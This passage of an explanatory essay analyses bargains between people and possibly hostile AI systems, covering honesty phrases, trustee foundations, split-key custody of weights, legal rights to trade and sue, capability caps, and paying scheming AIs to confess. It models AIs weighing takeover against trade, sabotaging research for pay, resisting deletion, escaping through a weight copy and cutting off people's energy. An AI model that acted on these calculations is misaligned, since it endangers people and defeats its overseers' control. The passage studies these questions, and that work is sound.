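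If the phrase appeared in 90% of genuine offers and 1% of false ones, an AI that saw it could be about 83% sure the offer was real. S would rise to 16.5 and the critical risk to about 0.69. A single well-known betrayal could undo most of these increases. A developer could also train a model to trust a false phrase, so Finnveden wants companies to promise not to deceive models about the phrase.

Companies can keep testing a model and tell it that some of what it has read on a subject is false, without saying which parts. *Being honest with AIs* estimates that this would keep most of the benefit of deceiving the model. The warning might even help deterrence, because an AI that suspects a tempting opportunity is a trap will put a lower value on F. But companies need to keep that suspicion from extending to their promises. Finnveden also proposes compensating AIs that suffer because they helped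 people, especially if people had deceived them about the situation.

Even if an AI trusts a company's honesty, the company may be unable to keep its word. It can go bankrupt or change owners, and a government can overrule it. A company in San Francisco also has no authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's distant future, and the taxonomy lists this among the main obstacles. If a company breaks a promise, the AI can't sue, because it isn't a legal person. Customers and journalists might notice if the promise was about a famous model, but they might never hear of a model the company used only internally.

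A foundation would help with some of this, because the AI would depend more on trusting the foundation's trustees than on trusting the company. Stastny and colleagues concede that legally binding the trustees might be hard, because no legal system has rules designed for it. Funding such a foundation before any AI asks for it could itself be persuasive, and so could small payments made promptly, which later models can read about.

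Schelling's advice for this kind of distrust was to visibly limit one's own ability to attack by surprise. In his example of a steady player and an erratic one, the steady player did better once it visibly could not attack without warning. Developers could keep the power to pause a model in seconds but give up the power to delete it on their own. An outside custodian might hold an encrypted copy of the weights, with the key split among several people so that none of them could run or destroy the copy alone. The quick pause would keep F low, and the custody arrangement would make the AI less dependent on the company's goodwill. But thieves, or an AI trying to escape, could also target the second copy.

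### Rights to trade, own and sue

Salib and Goldstein want the law to do more of the work. They first consider giving AIs only basic protection, such as a right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed. Companies could still make AIs work mostly for human purposes, which they call exploiting. The payoffs become as follows, with the AIs' first:

| | People exploit | People ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
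| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Obeying is now worth more to the AIs than fighting back when people exploit them, and people do best by exploiting AIs that obey. So this outcome is stable, and both sides get more than the 1,000 each would get from fighting.

This peace is odd, though, because the AIs would gain by attacking if people became kinder and left them alone. The AIs also have reason to doubt that their protection will last, since every improvement in their treatment reduces the human share. They may doubt it more if their own power is growing and people are considering a preventive strike.

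Slightly different payoffs would make the arrangement impossible, for example if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs over leaving them alone, so no division of 3,999 gives both sides enough.

The two authors therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides can gain. Companies already have all three rights, though nobody assumes that a company shares the public's goals. Property matters because an AI that couldn't keep its earnings would have no reason to trade. Without the right to sue for harm, which lawyers call a tort right, a person could force an AI to accept a deal by threatening to destroy it.

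A contract in which people and AIs agreed not to attack each other would be worthless, since the winner of a war would control the courts. But a court can enforce a contract to exchange some computing time for a vaccine design, and the two sides can make another one the next week.

In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, the total value of trade to each side exceeds the value of the attack.

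That sum treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein expect that discounting later gains would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if gains are steady, the total from trade may never reach the payoff from attacking. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, trading forever is worth 3,000. Trade beats the 5,000 from attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. With one exchange a day, an AI that faced more than about a 20% chance of removal each year would do better to attack, even if it were otherwise perfectly patient. Larger or growing gains would make it easier for trade to beat attacking, and Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be enormous. Still, an AI with the right to trade but no security against replacement has little reason to value trade.

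Valuable trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual attack is still a stable outcome and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If lasting trade is worth 8,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, an AI should trade as long as it puts q, the probability that humans attack, below 0.75. If trade is worth only 5,500, the limit falls to one third.

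Salib and Goldstein cite some encouraging evidence about trade and peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have had less religious violence, and in one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. We can only guess whether this carries over to AIs, because those traders were human, and neither side could copy itself or expect the other to replace it within a year.

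### Capped abilities and a political voice

Trade and payments are harder to rely on if one side is about to become much stronger. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would give people less reason to attack early and make a bargain more likely to keep suiting both sides. The cap would have to cover new models as well as existing ones. Otherwise a company could honour it for this year's AI while building a far stronger successor, and this year's AI would still have only a limited time to act.

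He also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. An AI with a political voice could try to change a law it disliked without fighting. He thinks civil war might otherwise be a danger, with AIs like an oppressed group inside a country.

Goldstein is more cautious about political rights in his work with Salib. A vote could protect AIs' property from governments that might tax it away. But voters also decide how to divide public money, and one side can get more only if the other gets less. Foreign companies keep their contracts and property without voting, because a country that robbed them would lose their business. Giving each AI one vote would also mean that an AI able to make a million copies of itself could gain a million votes.

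A separate AI state would be even riskier. Goldstein describes how AIs might set up a police force to protect themselves, and how it could grow strong enough to resist a small country. Such a force might make AIs less afraid of people, but it might also give people a very good reason to fear them.

### Arming and rewarding a hostile AI

The same worry applies to property, because a hostile AI could spend its earnings on computers, hired help or weapons. Suppose rights raise the value of coexistence from 60 to 80, but the AI's new wealth raises its chance of taking over from 30% to 50%. The critical risk then falls from 0.5 to 0.38, which makes an attack more likely. If the chance of taking over rises only to 35%, the critical risk rises to 0.56 and an attack becomes less likely. In this example, rights reduce the incentive to attack only if the chance of taking over stays below 40%.

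Salib and Goldstein answer this partly by limiting the rights. They would not let AIs improve themselves or copy themselves freely, since either could quickly change who would win a war. They would also deny AIs general privacy, which could hide new abilities and make their strength harder to judge. In deals, people can offer payments that an AI can't easily turn into power, such as a donation to a cause it cares about. But an ambitious AI will value such a payment less, and may want one that it can turn into power, which is the kind people should be most reluctant to give.

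Rewards can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to end. If a company pays AIs to stop sabotaging its research, an AI that had never considered sabotage has a reason to begin. An AI might also invent a hostile plan so that it could be paid to confess. Stastny and colleagues would pay only AIs that really were scheming and could help. This would rule out payment for invented plans, but not for stopping sabotage that an AI began for the money.

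A fixed reward for useful information seems safer than a reward for stopping a threat. Companies could also treat AIs that never schemed at least as well as those that confess. If a quiet retirement is worth 20 and a confession brings 22, an AI that is already hostile still gains by confessing, but an AI gains little by becoming hostile first. This limits the extra reward companies can offer for confessing, and the limit tightens if people decide they owe every AI decent treatment whatever it does.

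### When the AI becomes strong enough to break the deal

Promises may also stop working as AIs get stronger. The AI in the base example attacks once its chance of taking over passes 60%, regardless of what it fears. A better peace raises that limit, but less for an AI that always wants more. An AI that could do nearly everything it wanted with a modest share of the world's resources might value coexistence at 95, and would keep the peace until it was almost sure of winning.

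Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even a greedy superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, the AIs have to compete for them. If a single AI rules everyone, it gains from what people produce, so it would rather tax them than ruin them, as a sensible autocrat would. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but it offers little reassurance about promises, because an AI that rules and taxes people has already taken over.

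Thompson's autocrat also needs people to produce something worth taxing, and Salib and Goldstein's traders need people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AIs did every job better. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI with too few chips might pay people to maintain its servers and keep its own computing power for something it valued more.

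They acknowledge that the argument fails if people use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI short of electricity would do the maintenance itself, more efficiently than people would, and would have a strong reason to cut off people's supply.
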